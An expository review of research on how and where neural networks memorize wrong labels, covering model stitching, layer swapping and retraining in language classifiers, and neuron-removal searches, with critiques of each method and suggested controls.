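Layers from separately trained networks usually don't fit together directly. Two networks may both detect round shapes, but one may do it in channel 3 and the other in channel 40. Model stitching puts a small trained layer between them to translate. If A≤ℓ stands for the layers of network A up to layer ℓ, and B>ℓ for the layers of network B after it, the stitched network computes

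B>ℓ(s(A≤ℓ(x))),

where s is the connecting layer, or stitch. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* calls A the sender and B the receiver. The experimenter freezes both, trains only s and measures the accuracy of the result. If it is close to the receiver's own accuracy, the usual conclusion is that the two networks have functionally similar representations at that layer.

In convolutional networks, s is often a 1 × 1 convolution, which forms weighted sums of the channels at each position in the image. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) notes that such a stitch can be merged into the layer next to it, so the stitched network has the same architecture as the originals. The paper reports that two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights can be joined at any layer with almost no loss of accuracy. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave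 a similar result. If two clean networks can be joined almost without loss, a large change in accuracy after joining a noisy network to a clean one is probably related to the noise.

Maini and colleagues' retraining test is close to a special case of stitching. The reset layer acts as the stitch between the layers below it and the layers above it, and both sets of layers come from the same noisy network.

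### Clean early layers, noisy late layers, and the reverse

Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, compared a network trained on partly wrong labels with one trained only on correct labels. They report consistent findings across several noise rates, three datasets (SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and four architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and a convolutional network of their own design). An earlier abstract on the same question, *Understanding Memorization using Representation Similarity Analysis and Model Stitching*, combines stitching with centered kernel alignment, which compares two layers by whether they place the same pairs of images close together.

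Gupta and colleagues found that removing the effects of the noise from the early layers of the noisy network, which they call cleaning, sharply reduced memorization and improved generalization. Cleaning the layers up to a certain depth made the network generalize about as well as one trained without noise, and made its deeper layers functionally more similar to those of the clean network. A network with noisy early layers and clean deeper ones could not memorize the wrong labels perfectly.

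| Early layers | Deeper layers | Memorization of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Noisy | The noisy network itself |
| Clean | Noisy | Sharply reduced |
| Noisy | Clean | Less than perfect |
| Clean | Clean | None, since no labels were wrong |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the early layers are as important as the deeper ones for generalization, and that the deeper layers play the dominant role in memorization. Their argument for the second claim is that clean early layers are enough for good generalization, even when the later layers are noisy, but noisy early layers are not enough for full memorization.

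By the same standard, the noisy deeper layers are not sufficient either, because memorization dropped sharply when the layers before them were clean. Ranking the two parts would require comparing the size of both drops, with the networks divided at the same depth. The paper's abstract describes the reduction from cleaning the early layers as drastic, but "perfect memorization cannot be achieved" would be true of the reverse combination whether it kept 95% of the wrong labels or 15%. The results are much stronger evidence that full memorization depends on both parts than that the deeper part dominates.

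Rewinding a single early layer of VGG-16 never raised test accuracy, possibly because the mismatch with later layers hid any benefit. Changing several consecutive early layers and letting the network adjust would reduce that mismatch, which could explain the improvement in generalization. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

### Supplying a signal and turning it into a label

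The retraining and stitching results are compatible if memorization takes at least two steps, as it does in the toy network. In that case, early layers matter because they compute details that distinguish the mislabeled frog from other frogs, and later layers use those details to produce the wrong label, "truck".

A single early layer could still be redundant, either because several layers compute overlapping details or because training on the clean images is enough for one reset layer to learn to pass those details on. Replacing all the early layers at once also removes any overlapping copies. The two experiments also differ in how well the new layers fit the old ones, because Maini and colleagues trained the reset layer inside the noisy network, while the early layers from a clean network were trained with different later layers.

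That difference leaves two explanations for the effect of clean early layers. The noisy network's early layers may have learned something specifically about the mislabeled images. Or the later layers may have become tuned to the exact details those early layers passed on, even though the early layers stored nothing about the mislabeled images. Clean early layers would remove the wrong labels in both cases.

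The second explanation is plausible because networks trained on correct labels keep a lot of detail about individual images, as Becker and colleagues' random-label probes showed. *Model Stitching* (2023) provides further evidence. It found that a layer's representation could be stitched successfully to any proportionally earlier layer of the receiver. The researchers had expected each layer to match only a few nearby ones, because later layers were supposed to have discarded detail. One explanation they consider is that some networks keep most of an image's detail through all their layers.

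Two further experiments could separate the explanations. The first would freeze a clean network's early layers and train new later layers on the noisy labels. If the network memorized the wrong labels as well as before, the early layers would not need to learn anything from those labels to memorize them. The second would replace the noisy network's early layers with those of another noisy network, trained on different random wrong labels. If the original wrong labels vanished as completely as they do with clean early layers, the cause would more likely be the loss of a precise match between early and later layers than the removal of noise.

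Work on language models gives some support to the idea that memorized answers depend on layers that do general computation. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on reasoning tasks with some wrong labels still computed the correct answers internally after memorizing the wrong ones perfectly. Altering the activations involved in the general computation also substantially affected memorization. If image classifiers work similarly, replacing their early layers could erase a memorized wrong label by disturbing the general computation it depends on, even if those layers store nothing about the label.

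### What the connecting layer may learn

The main objection to stitching is that s is trained, so it may learn part of the task instead of only translating between the networks. This is a serious possibility in the deeper layers, where it has more weights. A 1 × 1 convolution has 4,096 weights between two layers of 64 channels and 262,144 between two layers of 512 channels, while CIFAR-10 at 10% noise has only 5,000 wrong labels. The stitch can memorize less than its number of weights suggests, because it is linear and uses the same weights at every position, but it may still store some of the labels.

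How much the objection matters depends on the combination and on the labels used to train the stitch.

| Combination | Stitch trained on noisy labels | Stitch trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean early, noisy late | It may restore some wrong labels, so a large drop is strong evidence | It may remove wrong labels itself, so the drop is harder to interpret |
| Noisy early, clean late | It may help to memorize, so a shortfall is strong evidence | It gives the network no reason to output wrong labels, so a shortfall is weak evidence |

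If the stitch was trained on noisy labels, Gupta and colleagues' two findings about memorization are stronger, because both combinations fell short even though the stitch could have helped them. If it was trained on correct labels, both findings need a control. The natural control is to join the noisy network's early layers to its own later layers through the same kind of stitch, trained in the same way. If the joined network still predicts the wrong labels, the stitch alone doesn't remove them. Maini and colleagues' retraining results suggest it might not, since the network usually predicted the wrong labels again after a layer was reset and retrained only on clean examples. But a reset layer begins from the same starting weights as the layer it replaces, which may make it easier to restore the original behavior.

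A different check uses an untrained sender. If a stitch can reach high accuracy on top of random early layers, then high accuracy with trained early layers is weak evidence about what those layers have learned.

The stitch can also be trained without labels. *Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024) trains each stitch to reproduce the activations of the layer it replaces, by minimizing the average squared difference between the two. The paper reports that this works even when the two layers' activations have very different averages and spreads, which tends to make stitches trained on the task fail. In a study of label noise, the stitch would have to train only on clean images. The noisy network's late activations group mislabeled images by their wrong labels, so a stitch trained on those images could learn about the wrong labels.

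*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) avoids the problem by joining networks without a stitch. The networks must be closely related, so the paper uses pairs that share the first part of their training and then continue separately. One could train a single network for a few epochs, make two copies, and continue training one on noisy labels and the other on correct ones. The copies might diverge too much to fit together, but joining two copies that both continued on correct labels would show how much damage joining does by itself.

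Even when a stitch learns nothing about the task, its success may not show that two networks are functionally similar. Smith and Marcu (2024), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, construct cases in which two networks make the same predictions but represent very different information, and argue that stitching can't measure how much information networks share. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* raises a related concern about networks that reach the same answers through different shortcuts. These concerns weaken Gupta and colleagues' finding that cleaning the early layers makes the deeper ones more like those of a clean network, because the later layers could work with each other's inputs while relying on different features. They matter less for the drop in memorization, which one can measure by counting how many mislabeled images still receive their wrong labels.

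## Language classifiers: memorization spread over layers and dependent on the task

Researchers can swap layers between two networks without training a connecting layer if both networks start from the same weights and stay close to them. Language classifiers often meet this condition because researchers usually pretrain a network on a large amount of general text, then fine-tune it, or continue training it, on a small labeled dataset. If they fine-tune one copy on correct labels and another on partly wrong ones, the two copies may still be similar enough to swap layers directly.

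Verna Dankers and Ivan Titov used this in their 2024 paper *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* They fine-tuned four pretrained models (BERT-base, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m) separately on each of 12 classification tasks. All four are transformers with 12 layers and about 85 million weights, not counting the embeddings that turn words into vectors. Five of the tasks test general language understanding, including RTE (whether one text follows from another) and WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). The others involve sentiment, hate speech or topics. For example, SST-2 divides film reviews into positive and negative, and TREC sorts questions by type.

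For each task, Dankers and Titov changed 15% of the training labels to a randomly chosen wrong one. The training sets have about 2,500 to 16,000 examples, so a model had to memorize roughly 375 to 2,400 wrong labels. They trained each model for 50 epochs with the embeddings frozen, well past the point where it fitted nearly all the labels. They also fine-tuned each model on the original labels, using the same random seeds.

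### Four methods

Dankers and Titov looked for the memorized labels in four ways.

- Swapping: replace layers of the noisy model with the same layers of the model trained on correct labels, without further training.
- Retraining: repeat Maini and colleagues' test, but start from the pretrained weights and train for five epochs.
- Forgetting gradients: compute how strongly each layer's weights would have to change to raise the loss on the mislabeled examples.
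- Probing: train a small classifier on each layer's representations to tell mislabeled examples from clean ones, and credit a layer with any improvement over the layer before it.

They scored the first two methods by memorization error, the share of mislabeled examples for which the altered model no longer outputs the wrong label. They scaled this error so that replacing all 12 layers gives a value of 1. The scaling is necessary because a model that has not memorized a wrong label may still output it by mistake, especially when there are only two classes.

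### A test with a known answer

Claims about where a network stores a label are hard to check because the true location is normally unknown. Dankers and Titov therefore built models in which they controlled the location. Each model learned two tasks at once. One was RTE, and training on it could change every layer. The other had some wrong labels, and training on it could change only two layers: 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12. A method succeeded if its top-ranked layer was one of those two. A random guess would succeed one time in six.

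Swapping and retraining nearly always picked a correct layer, while probing and gradients did so just over 60% of the time. The gradient method's accuracy depended heavily on the model. On the two tasks that Dankers and Titov used to tune it, 75% of its top-ranked layers were correct in BERT and GPT-Neo, but only 8% were correct in Pythia, which is worse than guessing. Part of the problem is that gradients can be large for reasons unrelated to memorization. In a BERT model whose layers had been frozen throughout fine-tuning, the method still tended to pick the final layers.

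The test is particularly easy for swapping and retraining, as Dankers and Titov acknowledge. It confines the noisy task's changes to two whole layers, and these methods replace whole layers, so only replacing one of those two directly removes some of the changes. Near-perfect scores here don't guarantee similar accuracy in an ordinary model, where layers may duplicate one another's contributions.

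The test is also somewhat unfair to probing. If the noisy task changed only layers 1 and 2, the difference between mislabeled and clean examples might be too small to detect before layer 4. A probe that pointed to layer 4 would correctly identify where the difference becomes readable, but the test would count that as an error. Some of the errors may also reflect noisy probe scores. Even so, they are a reason not to infer where memorization is stored from where it can be read, because in this test the experimenters knew which weights the wrong labels had changed.

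### Replacing blocks of layers

When all layers could learn from the wrong labels, replacing a single layer rarely had much effect. Even when the most influential layer was replaced, the memorization error stayed below 15% in most combinations of model and task, which agrees with the retraining results on image classifiers.

Dankers and Titov also replaced all 78 blocks of consecutive layers, from single layers to the whole model. The memorization errors below are for OPT on two tasks, rounded to one decimal place.

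| Layers replaced | RTE, swapping | SST-2, swapping | RTE, retraining | SST-2, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Last 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| First 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Last 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| First 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Last 8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Fully reversing memorization took 7 to 10 of the 12 layers, depending on the task and method, even when the block started at the first layer.

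The rows for six layers divide the model at the same depth both ways, a comparison missing from the stitching experiments on image classifiers. OPT lost 80% to 90% of the wrong labels when the early layers were clean and the late ones noisy, but only 30% to 40% when the early layers were noisy and the late ones clean. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the deeper layers dominate memorization in image classifiers, but in these two language tasks the early half mattered more.

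On RTE, the model again produced nearly all of the wrong labels after its last six layers were retrained, so most of what it needed must have been in the frozen parts, chiefly the first six layers. Even after the last eight layers were retrained, the error was only 0.2.

Swapping is harder to interpret because the model trained on correct labels had seen the same examples. If a positive film review is mislabeled "negative", the noisy model learns to call it negative and the other model learns to call it positive. Swapping therefore removes some of what the noisy model learned about the wrong label and adds some of what the other model learned about the right one. This could make swapping look more effective than removal alone. Retraining avoids this problem because the reset layers never train on the mislabeled examples, and with retraining, the early layers still mattered more.

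General damage is a smaller concern here than with rewinding. Across all the blocks, the swapped models misclassified only 0.3% of clean training examples on average. However, both models had learned the same labels for those examples, so layers from either model contributed to the same answers. The two models had learned different labels only for the mislabeled examples.

These errors are averages over many examples, and Dankers and Titov note that individual wrong labels might be stored more locally, with one depending only on layer 2, for example, and another only on layer 9. Their results rule this out for many of the wrong labels in OPT on SST-2. If each label depended on a single layer, replacing a block of layers would reverse only the labels that were also reversed by replacing one of those layers alone. Replacing the first six layers one at a time reversed at most 40% of the wrong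 labels in total, allowing for rounding, while replacing all six together reversed at least 85%. So at least 45% of the wrong labels were reversed by replacing the whole block but not by replacing any one of its layers.

### The center of gravity

To compare tasks and models, Dankers and Titov summarized each set of results as a memorization center of gravity. This is an average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer matters:

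center of gravity = Σ αᵢ · i, with αᵢ = eᵢ / Σ eⱼ,

where eᵢ is the average memorization error of the blocks that include layer i. In a four-layer network with errors of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The center of gravity is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.0. If all four layers mattered equally, it would be 2.5.

In a 12-layer model, the average is 6.5 if all layers are equally important. The rounded swapping results for OPT give about 5.9 on RTE and 6.1 on SST-2. These values are close to neutral, although replacing the first six layers had a far larger effect than replacing the last six. Large blocks contain most of the layers, so all layers get nearly the same score from them, which pulls the average toward the middle. The order of the tasks is therefore more informative than the values.

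That order was similar in all four models. For retraining, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order of tasks. Early layers generally mattered more, most clearly for the language-understanding tasks. On Stormfront, a hate speech dataset, the later layers of OPT were slightly more important than the ones before them.

Dankers and Titov found the result for language understanding somewhat surprising. Researchers usually consider these tasks more complex than recognizing a topic or sentiment, and expect models to handle complex tasks in higher layers, so one might expect models to memorize the wrong labels there too.

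The rankings from swapping and retraining correlated at 0.97. The gradient rankings correlated with both at almost 0.8, and the probing rankings at less than 0.6. Probing also placed memorization in deeper layers than swapping and retraining did. This would be expected if a wrong label becomes readable some layers after the weights that start to produce it.

### A gradual drift toward the wrong class

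Dankers and Titov also followed the mislabeled examples from layer to layer. For a pair of classes, they computed the centroid (the average representation) of each class at every layer and projected the examples onto the line between the two centroids. If μ_t is the centroid of an example's true class, μ_w that of the class on its wrong label, and h the example's own representation, its position on the line can be written as

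(h − μ_w) · (μ_t − μ_w) / ‖μ_t − μ_w‖².

This measure is 1 at the centroid of the true class and 0 at the centroid of the wrong class. A positive film review labeled "negative" would start closer to 1 and end near 0.

In nearly all the models and tasks, the mislabeled examples moved gradually toward the wrong class, starting in the first layers. Dankers and Titov define the crossing as the first layer at which these examples are, on average, closer to the wrong class. In OPT, swapping in the first six layers of the clean model prevented the crossing in every task. Swapping in the last six prevented it in only a few, such as TREC, because in tasks like RTE and WiC the examples had already crossed. Early layers may be important because an intervention works better before the representation has moved far.

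The gradual drift in language classifiers differs from the abrupt change that Stephenson and colleagues measured in the last layers of VGG-16, but this may be partly because the measures differ. The centroid analysis shows small average shifts toward the wrong class that may not affect manifold capacity. The memorization ratio of Zhou and colleagues is closer to the centroid analysis. In ResNets, this ratio also rose with depth, but it reached the halfway point between the classes only in the final layers. Image and language classifiers may therefore differ mainly in how early the drift reaches the halfway point, rather than in whether it is gradual.

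Dankers and Titov do not use the centroid analysis to locate memorization, because it reduces representations with hundreds of dimensions to a single line. It can also fail, as in Pythia's early layers, where the two centroids for CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, were so close together that an example's position between them meant little. As a check, they trained one set of probes on the original labels and another on the noisy ones. The layer at which the noisy-label probes did clearly better on the mislabeled examples correlated with the crossing at 0.84.

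Becker and colleagues also attached their random-label probes to RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT, which they trained to classify questions from Yahoo! Answers. The probes predicted the random labels best at layer 7 and less well after that, whereas in the vision transformer they had done better in later layers. The details of individual examples needed for memorization can therefore be available by the middle of a language classifier. The result doesn't show where the model would store wrong labels, because the link between each example and its random label was again in the probe.

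### Better generalization, deeper memorization

The mislabeled examples crossed at different depths in different tasks. Dankers and Titov compared this depth with the layer at which the two classes stopped overlapping. In topic classification, the classes separated early and the mislabeled examples crossed late, while the reverse was true in many of the language-understanding tasks.

They suspected that this was related to how well the models generalize. To measure generalization, they trained models on random halves of each dataset with 30 different seeds. They calculated the share of examples for which a model that had not trained on the example gave its label an above-chance probability. The table shows the rank correlations between this score and three measures of how deep memorization lies.

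| Measure of depth | All models | BERT | OPT | GPT-Neo | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Layer where noisy-label probes do better | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Center of gravity | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Models memorized in deeper layers on tasks where they generalized better. The correlations were similar for validation accuracy, though the one with OPT's center of gravity (0.52) was not statistically significant.

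A plausible explanation is that a model can override a correct prediction only if it has learned to make one. A model that generalizes well to new questions in TREC first recognizes the type of a mislabeled question and then has to change its answer to match the wrong label. On a task where it generalizes poorly, it also has to fit many of the correct labels individually, so it has to treat mislabeled and clean examples similarly from the start. Consistent with this, probes had more trouble telling mislabeled from clean examples in the language-understanding tasks. The early regrouping that Stephenson and colleagues saw with overlapping artificial classes may have the same explanation.

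With only 12 tasks, though, other differences between them could produce the same correlation. The number of classes could be one, since five of the six tasks with the latest crossings had more than two. Dankers and Titov reduced those tasks to their two most common classes and repeated the analysis with one seed. The crossing moved forward by an average of 0.85 layers, but the tasks still differed clearly from the language-understanding ones. Training set size doesn't seem to explain the pattern either, since BoolQ and CoLA, two of the language-understanding tasks, each have more examples than either topic task.

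The findings also apply to labels changed at random, which may behave differently from the unusual examples in real datasets. Dankers and Titov mention sarcastic reviews, whose correct label is the opposite of what their literal wording suggests. A model may be able to learn something general about sarcasm, whereas randomly changed labels follow no pattern.

### Larger models

Dankers and Titov repeated the swapping experiment and the centroid analysis on OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers and more than ten times as many weights as the smaller models. Memorization was again gradual, and the tasks came in a similar order. Their centers of gravity correlated at 0.73 to 0.87 with those in the four smaller models, and their crossings correlated at 0.94. But the lowest layers mattered much less than in the smaller models, and when only a few layers were swapped, the middle ones had the largest effect.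 The importance of the first layers may therefore be specific to small models, while gradual memorization and the differences between tasks seem more general. This check used only one pair of models per task.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation after corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or target answers. Compared with fine-tuning on clean data, fine-tuning on the corrupted data generally altered representations more in later layers. The paper concludes that noise mainly affects the layers that hold the most task-specific information.

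This is weak evidence about where the models memorized wrong labels, because the comparison used clean test examples rather than the corrupted training examples. A large difference in the last layers may also have begun in much earlier layers. For the two larger models, training kept the original weights fixed and adjusted only small additions to them, which may limit how much a model can memorize.

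Late layers may also change more in fine-tuning when there are no wrong labels. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how far the weights moved in the language model OLMo2-13B. The changes were very small in the early layers and grew steadily after the midpoint. The paper infers that the late layers encode most of the knowledge needed for a new task. But in the rewinding experiments of Zhang, Bengio and Singer, how far a layer's weights moved did not reliably predict how much the network depended on that layer.

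Results on text that models can recite word for word suggest the opposite. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given its first 32 tokens (words or parts of words), produced the next 32 exactly. They estimated how much the updates to each layer lowered the loss on such passages, and found that the contributions were spread over the whole model but strongest in the lower layers. Reciting a passage is a different task from overriding a class label, and Eichin and colleagues say it remains open whether their findings extend to noisy labels. *Reason to Rote* studied wrong answers in small models trained from scratch on arithmetic and relational reasoning, and also found them stored in a distributed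 way.

None of these newer studies replaced layers in a large model that had memorized wrong labels. Retraining the later layers of Llama-2-7B on clean examples would help show whether the late changes in its representations matter for memorization.

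## How few neurons carry a memorized label

Replacing a layer changes hundreds of neurons at once, so it can't show whether a wrong label depends on most of them or only two or three. A wrong label could also depend on just a few neurons spread across many layers. Maini and colleagues concluded that this is often the case in image classifiers, based on a search that switches off neurons one by one until the network's prediction changes.

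### The search

The search handles one training example at a time. For a frog mislabeled "truck", it works as follows:

1. Add random (Gaussian) noise to the image five times, run the five copies through the network and average the outputs.
2. Compute the loss of this averaged output on the label "truck", and the average loss on a random batch of training examples.
3. Use the gradient to score each neuron by how much changing it would raise the first loss without raising the second.
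4. Set the activation of the highest-scoring neuron to zero. In a convolutional layer, this switches off a whole channel.
5. Repeat these steps, keeping the removed neurons at zero, until the network no longer answers "truck". The result is the number of neurons removed.

As a formula, each round picks the layer l and neuron j given by

arg max over l, j of [∇θₗ (ℓ(F̄(xᵢ), yᵢ) − (1/n) L(S, F̄))]ⱼ,

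where F̄ is the network with its output averaged over the noisy copies, ℓ is its loss on example xᵢ with label yᵢ, L(S, F̄) is its total loss on n training examples S, and θₗ stands for the weights of layer l. The subtracted term protects the other examples. A neuron that the network needs for every truck gets a low score, because removing it would raise the loss on the batch too.

The gradient makes it unnecessary to switch off every neuron in turn, but it estimates the effect of a small change, and setting an activation to zero can be a large change. The search also never reverses an earlier choice. Its count is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number of neurons that would flip the answer.

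Maini and colleagues added the input noise because tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can flip a network's prediction. A search guided by gradients might exploit the same weakness and find neurons that matter only for one exact pattern of pixels. The noise makes this harder, but it may also lower the neuron counts for mislabeled images. If a wrong label depends on fine details of one image, noise could weaken the network's prediction of that label before the search removes any neurons. Maini and colleagues don't report counts without the noise.

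### Five neurons against sixteen

The search covered 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images in ResNet-9 models trained with 10% label noise, with each image's neuron count averaged over 30 training runs. Flipping the model's prediction took 5.1 neurons on average for mislabeled images and 15.7 for clean ones. For more than 90% of the mislabeled images, it took fewer than 10.

The averaging makes the counts more reliable, but it doesn't show which neurons matter, because channels don't correspond from one training run to the next.

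Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10 percentage points higher after removing the neurons for a mislabeled image than after removing those for a clean image. Part of this difference must come from the number of neurons removed, since the search removed three times as many for the average clean image. Removing equal numbers would make the comparison fairer.

The selected neurons were spread over several layers, mostly the same ones for both groups. This fits the rewinding results, in which mislabeled and clean images depended on similar layers. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a comparable spread for correctly labeled minority examples, which don't fit a shortcut that works for most of the training data. Disturbing one to three selected neurons affected accuracy on these examples most, and the important neurons were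 in several early layers rather than the last few.

The count also works as a detector of wrong labels, which flags an image as mislabeled if it needs fewer removals than some threshold. Maini and colleagues measured the detector's performance with the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random mislabeled image as more suspicious than a random clean one.

| Signal | AUC on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise |
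|---|---|
| Number of neurons removed before the answer flips | 0.89 |
| How late in training the network learns the example | 0.87 |
| How soon the network forgets the example once training leaves it out | 0.93 |

The detector is useful whether or not the neurons it removes store anything. Learning time does almost as well without any information about neurons, and forgetting time does better. All three may be detecting that a network has learned wrong labels only weakly.

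### Do these neurons store the label?

A prediction with a small margin flips easily, wherever the network stores it. Suppose a network has 200 neurons, and each one either raises or lowers the given label's margin over the highest-scoring other label by 1.

| Image | Neurons adding 1 | Neurons subtracting 1 | Margin | Removals needed to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | 102 | 98 | 4 | 5 |
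| Clean | 107 | 93 | 14 | 15 |

The search would return 5 neurons for the mislabeled image and 15 for the clean one, close to the averages in ResNet-9. But the network's answer for each image depends equally on more than a hundred neurons, and the two answers differ only in margin. Mislabeled images probably have smaller margins. Baldock and colleagues found that images whose predictions settle late tend to have small margins, and predictions for mislabeled images settle late.

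The five neurons in this example are also arbitrary. Any five of the 102 would flip the answer, so there are about 83 million such sets. The search returns one of them without showing that others exist.

*Finding NeMo* (2024) reported that individual neurons were responsible for the training images reproduced by a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by gradually removing noise. But *Finding DoRI* (2025) found that different pruning methods select inconsistent sets of weights for the same memorized image. It also found that different prompt representations that produced the same image could lead to quite different activations inside the model. Both findings count against the idea that one small set of neurons holds the image.

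Many wrong labels can also depend on the same neuron. If each wrong label in Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptron depended on five neurons, the average neuron would be involved in about 115 labels. In language models, passages that the model can recite also share neurons. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes earlier benchmarks in which removing the neurons linked to one passage often affected others. *LACUNA* (2026), a test bed for removing knowledge from language models, cites a similar finding that methods for locating these neurons identify largely the same ones for different memorized passages.

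The search does include some controls. The batch term steers it away from neurons that everything depends on, the noise discourages flukes, and the clean images provide a comparison. They support the claim that a few removals can flip a wrong label with limited damage elsewhere. To show that the removed neurons store the label, one would need further controls:

- Compare mislabeled images with clean images that have the same margin. If the counts still differ, fragility alone can't explain the gap.
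- Remove equally many random neurons from the same layers, to see how often the answer flips anyway.
- Record the new answer. The search stops at any answer other than "truck". A return to "frog" would suggest that the override has gone, while "ship" would suggest general damage.
- Repeat the search with the first set of neurons off limits. If it quickly finds another set, the first one was not special.
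- Run the search on a network where the location is known in advance. *LACUNA* takes this approach with language models, by training only chosen weights on the material to be memorized. Maini and colleagues already have suitable image classifiers, since they also developed a training method, example-tied dropout, that directs memorization to chosen neurons.

They also didn't report results from the neuron search on atypical images with correct labels. Those results would help show whether low counts are specific to wrong labels or common to all examples that are hard for the network.

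### Wrong answers built on right ones

Zeroing a neuron can put it in a state it never reaches in normal use. A gentler test is to restore the activation the neuron had before the network memorized the wrong label. *Reason to Rote* reports such experiments on small transformers trained from scratch on two tasks with known solution methods.

In the first task, a four-layer model learned 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers. In 5% of them, the researchers replaced the answer with a random number that differed from the correct one in every digit. In the second task, an eight-layer model learned single facts, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and 6,400 questions that each require two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Again, 5% of the questions had wrong answers. By the end of training, both models gave nearly all the wrong answers they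 had trained on and answered nearly all new questions correctly.

The researchers used a method called the logit lens to see what the addition model computed before it gave a wrong answer. They applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers and looked at the first digit of the answer.

| Layer of the addition model | Reads the correct digit | Reads the memorized wrong digit |
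|---|---|---|
| One before the last | About 50% | About 10% |
| Last | About 0% | About 100% |

The answers have eight possible first digits, so 10% is roughly what guessing would give. The model had computed much of the correct answer and then overrode it in the last layer. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the correct sum almost perfectly, although it had never seen that sum in training. On the two-hop questions, a linear probe on layer 5 recovered the correct answer for over 30% of the mislabeled questions held out from the probe's training, compared with 5% by chance.

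To test whether the model computes the correct and wrong answers independently, the researchers estimated which connections between the model's parts each kind of answer depends on. The two sets overlapped heavily, and the connections for correct answers to new questions were often a subset of those for memorized wrong answers. The researchers then erased the linear trace of the intermediate person (Drew, in the example) from the activations. This made the memorized answers substantially less likely, especially at layer 2, though it harmed correct answers to new questions more. The drop suggests that the model uses the intermediate person to produce memorized answers, rather than going straight from the question to the answer.

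Memorized answers also drew on several parts of the input. Two attention heads (the components that pass information between positions in the text) read the first digits of the numbers being added. Disabling them damaged correct addition severely and memorized answers less. Disabling the heads that read the second digits damaged memorized answers about as much as disabling the first two did, but damaged correct answers only a little. If the model had looked up each wrong answer using the whole addition problem as a key, losing either pair of digits should have destroyed the answer.

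A single neuron can serve both purposes. In one example, the model had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, where the correct sum is 7564. Before memorization, the neuron with the most influence on this wrong answer was strongly active for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. Afterward it kept roughly the same pattern, but its activation on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. The researchers call such exceptions "outlier heuristics" and found similar ones for other memorized sums.

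A search that sets neurons to zero would miss this neuron, because the wrong answer depends on it staying almost inactive and setting it to zero would change very little. The search could only find the neurons that suppress it. A low count in ResNet-9 may therefore leave out some of the neurons that carry a label.

To test whether such shifts matter in general, the researchers replaced all the activations in one layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, with activations from before memorization. In the higher layers, this sharply weakened the memorized answers but barely affected correct answers to new sums. In the lower layers, even substituting activations from an unrelated sum did only mild damage, so those neurons mattered less for either kind of answer.

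Like swapping in layers from a clean model, the replacement may add evidence for the right answer as well as remove support for the wrong one. The drop from 2.07 to 0.18 doesn't have this problem, because it comes from directly comparing the same neuron before and after.

These models were small, had no pretraining, and were trained with few wrong labels (2% to 10%). The researchers also trained one larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from random weights on the addition task. The correct answer also appeared in its earlier layers and the wrong one in its later layers.

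### Neurons that specialize in exceptions

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a network whose memorizing neurons were largely separate from the rest. The network had one layer of 500 hidden neurons and learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. It trained on half of the 9,409 possible pairs, and 35% of the training pairs, or about 1,650, had random answers. Without regularization, the network fitted nearly all the training answers, including the random ones, and also answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly.

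The task makes it possible to recognize neurons that follow the rule. Remainders go around in a circle, like hours on a clock, and a known exact solution uses neurons whose weights rise and fall as a regular wave over the numbers 0 to 96. Doshi and colleagues measured how close each neuron came to such a wave. A Fourier transform splits a neuron's weights into frequencies with strengths ũ₁, …, ũₚ, where p is 97. The inverse participation ratio is

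IPR = Σ |ũₖ|⁴ / (Σ |ũₖ|²)².

Each neuron has three sets of weights, one for the first number, one for the second and one for the answer. A set scores 1 if all its strength lies in a single frequency component and 1/p if its strength is spread evenly. The neuron's score is the average over the three sets. In the trained network, the neurons' scores formed two clusters, one high and one low.

Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons first steadily reduced accuracy on the corrupted pairs, while accuracy on clean and unseen pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy leveled off near 65%, the share of pairs with uncorrupted answers. Removing the highest-scoring neurons first reduced accuracy on unseen and clean pairs, while the network continued to produce the corrupted answers for longer.

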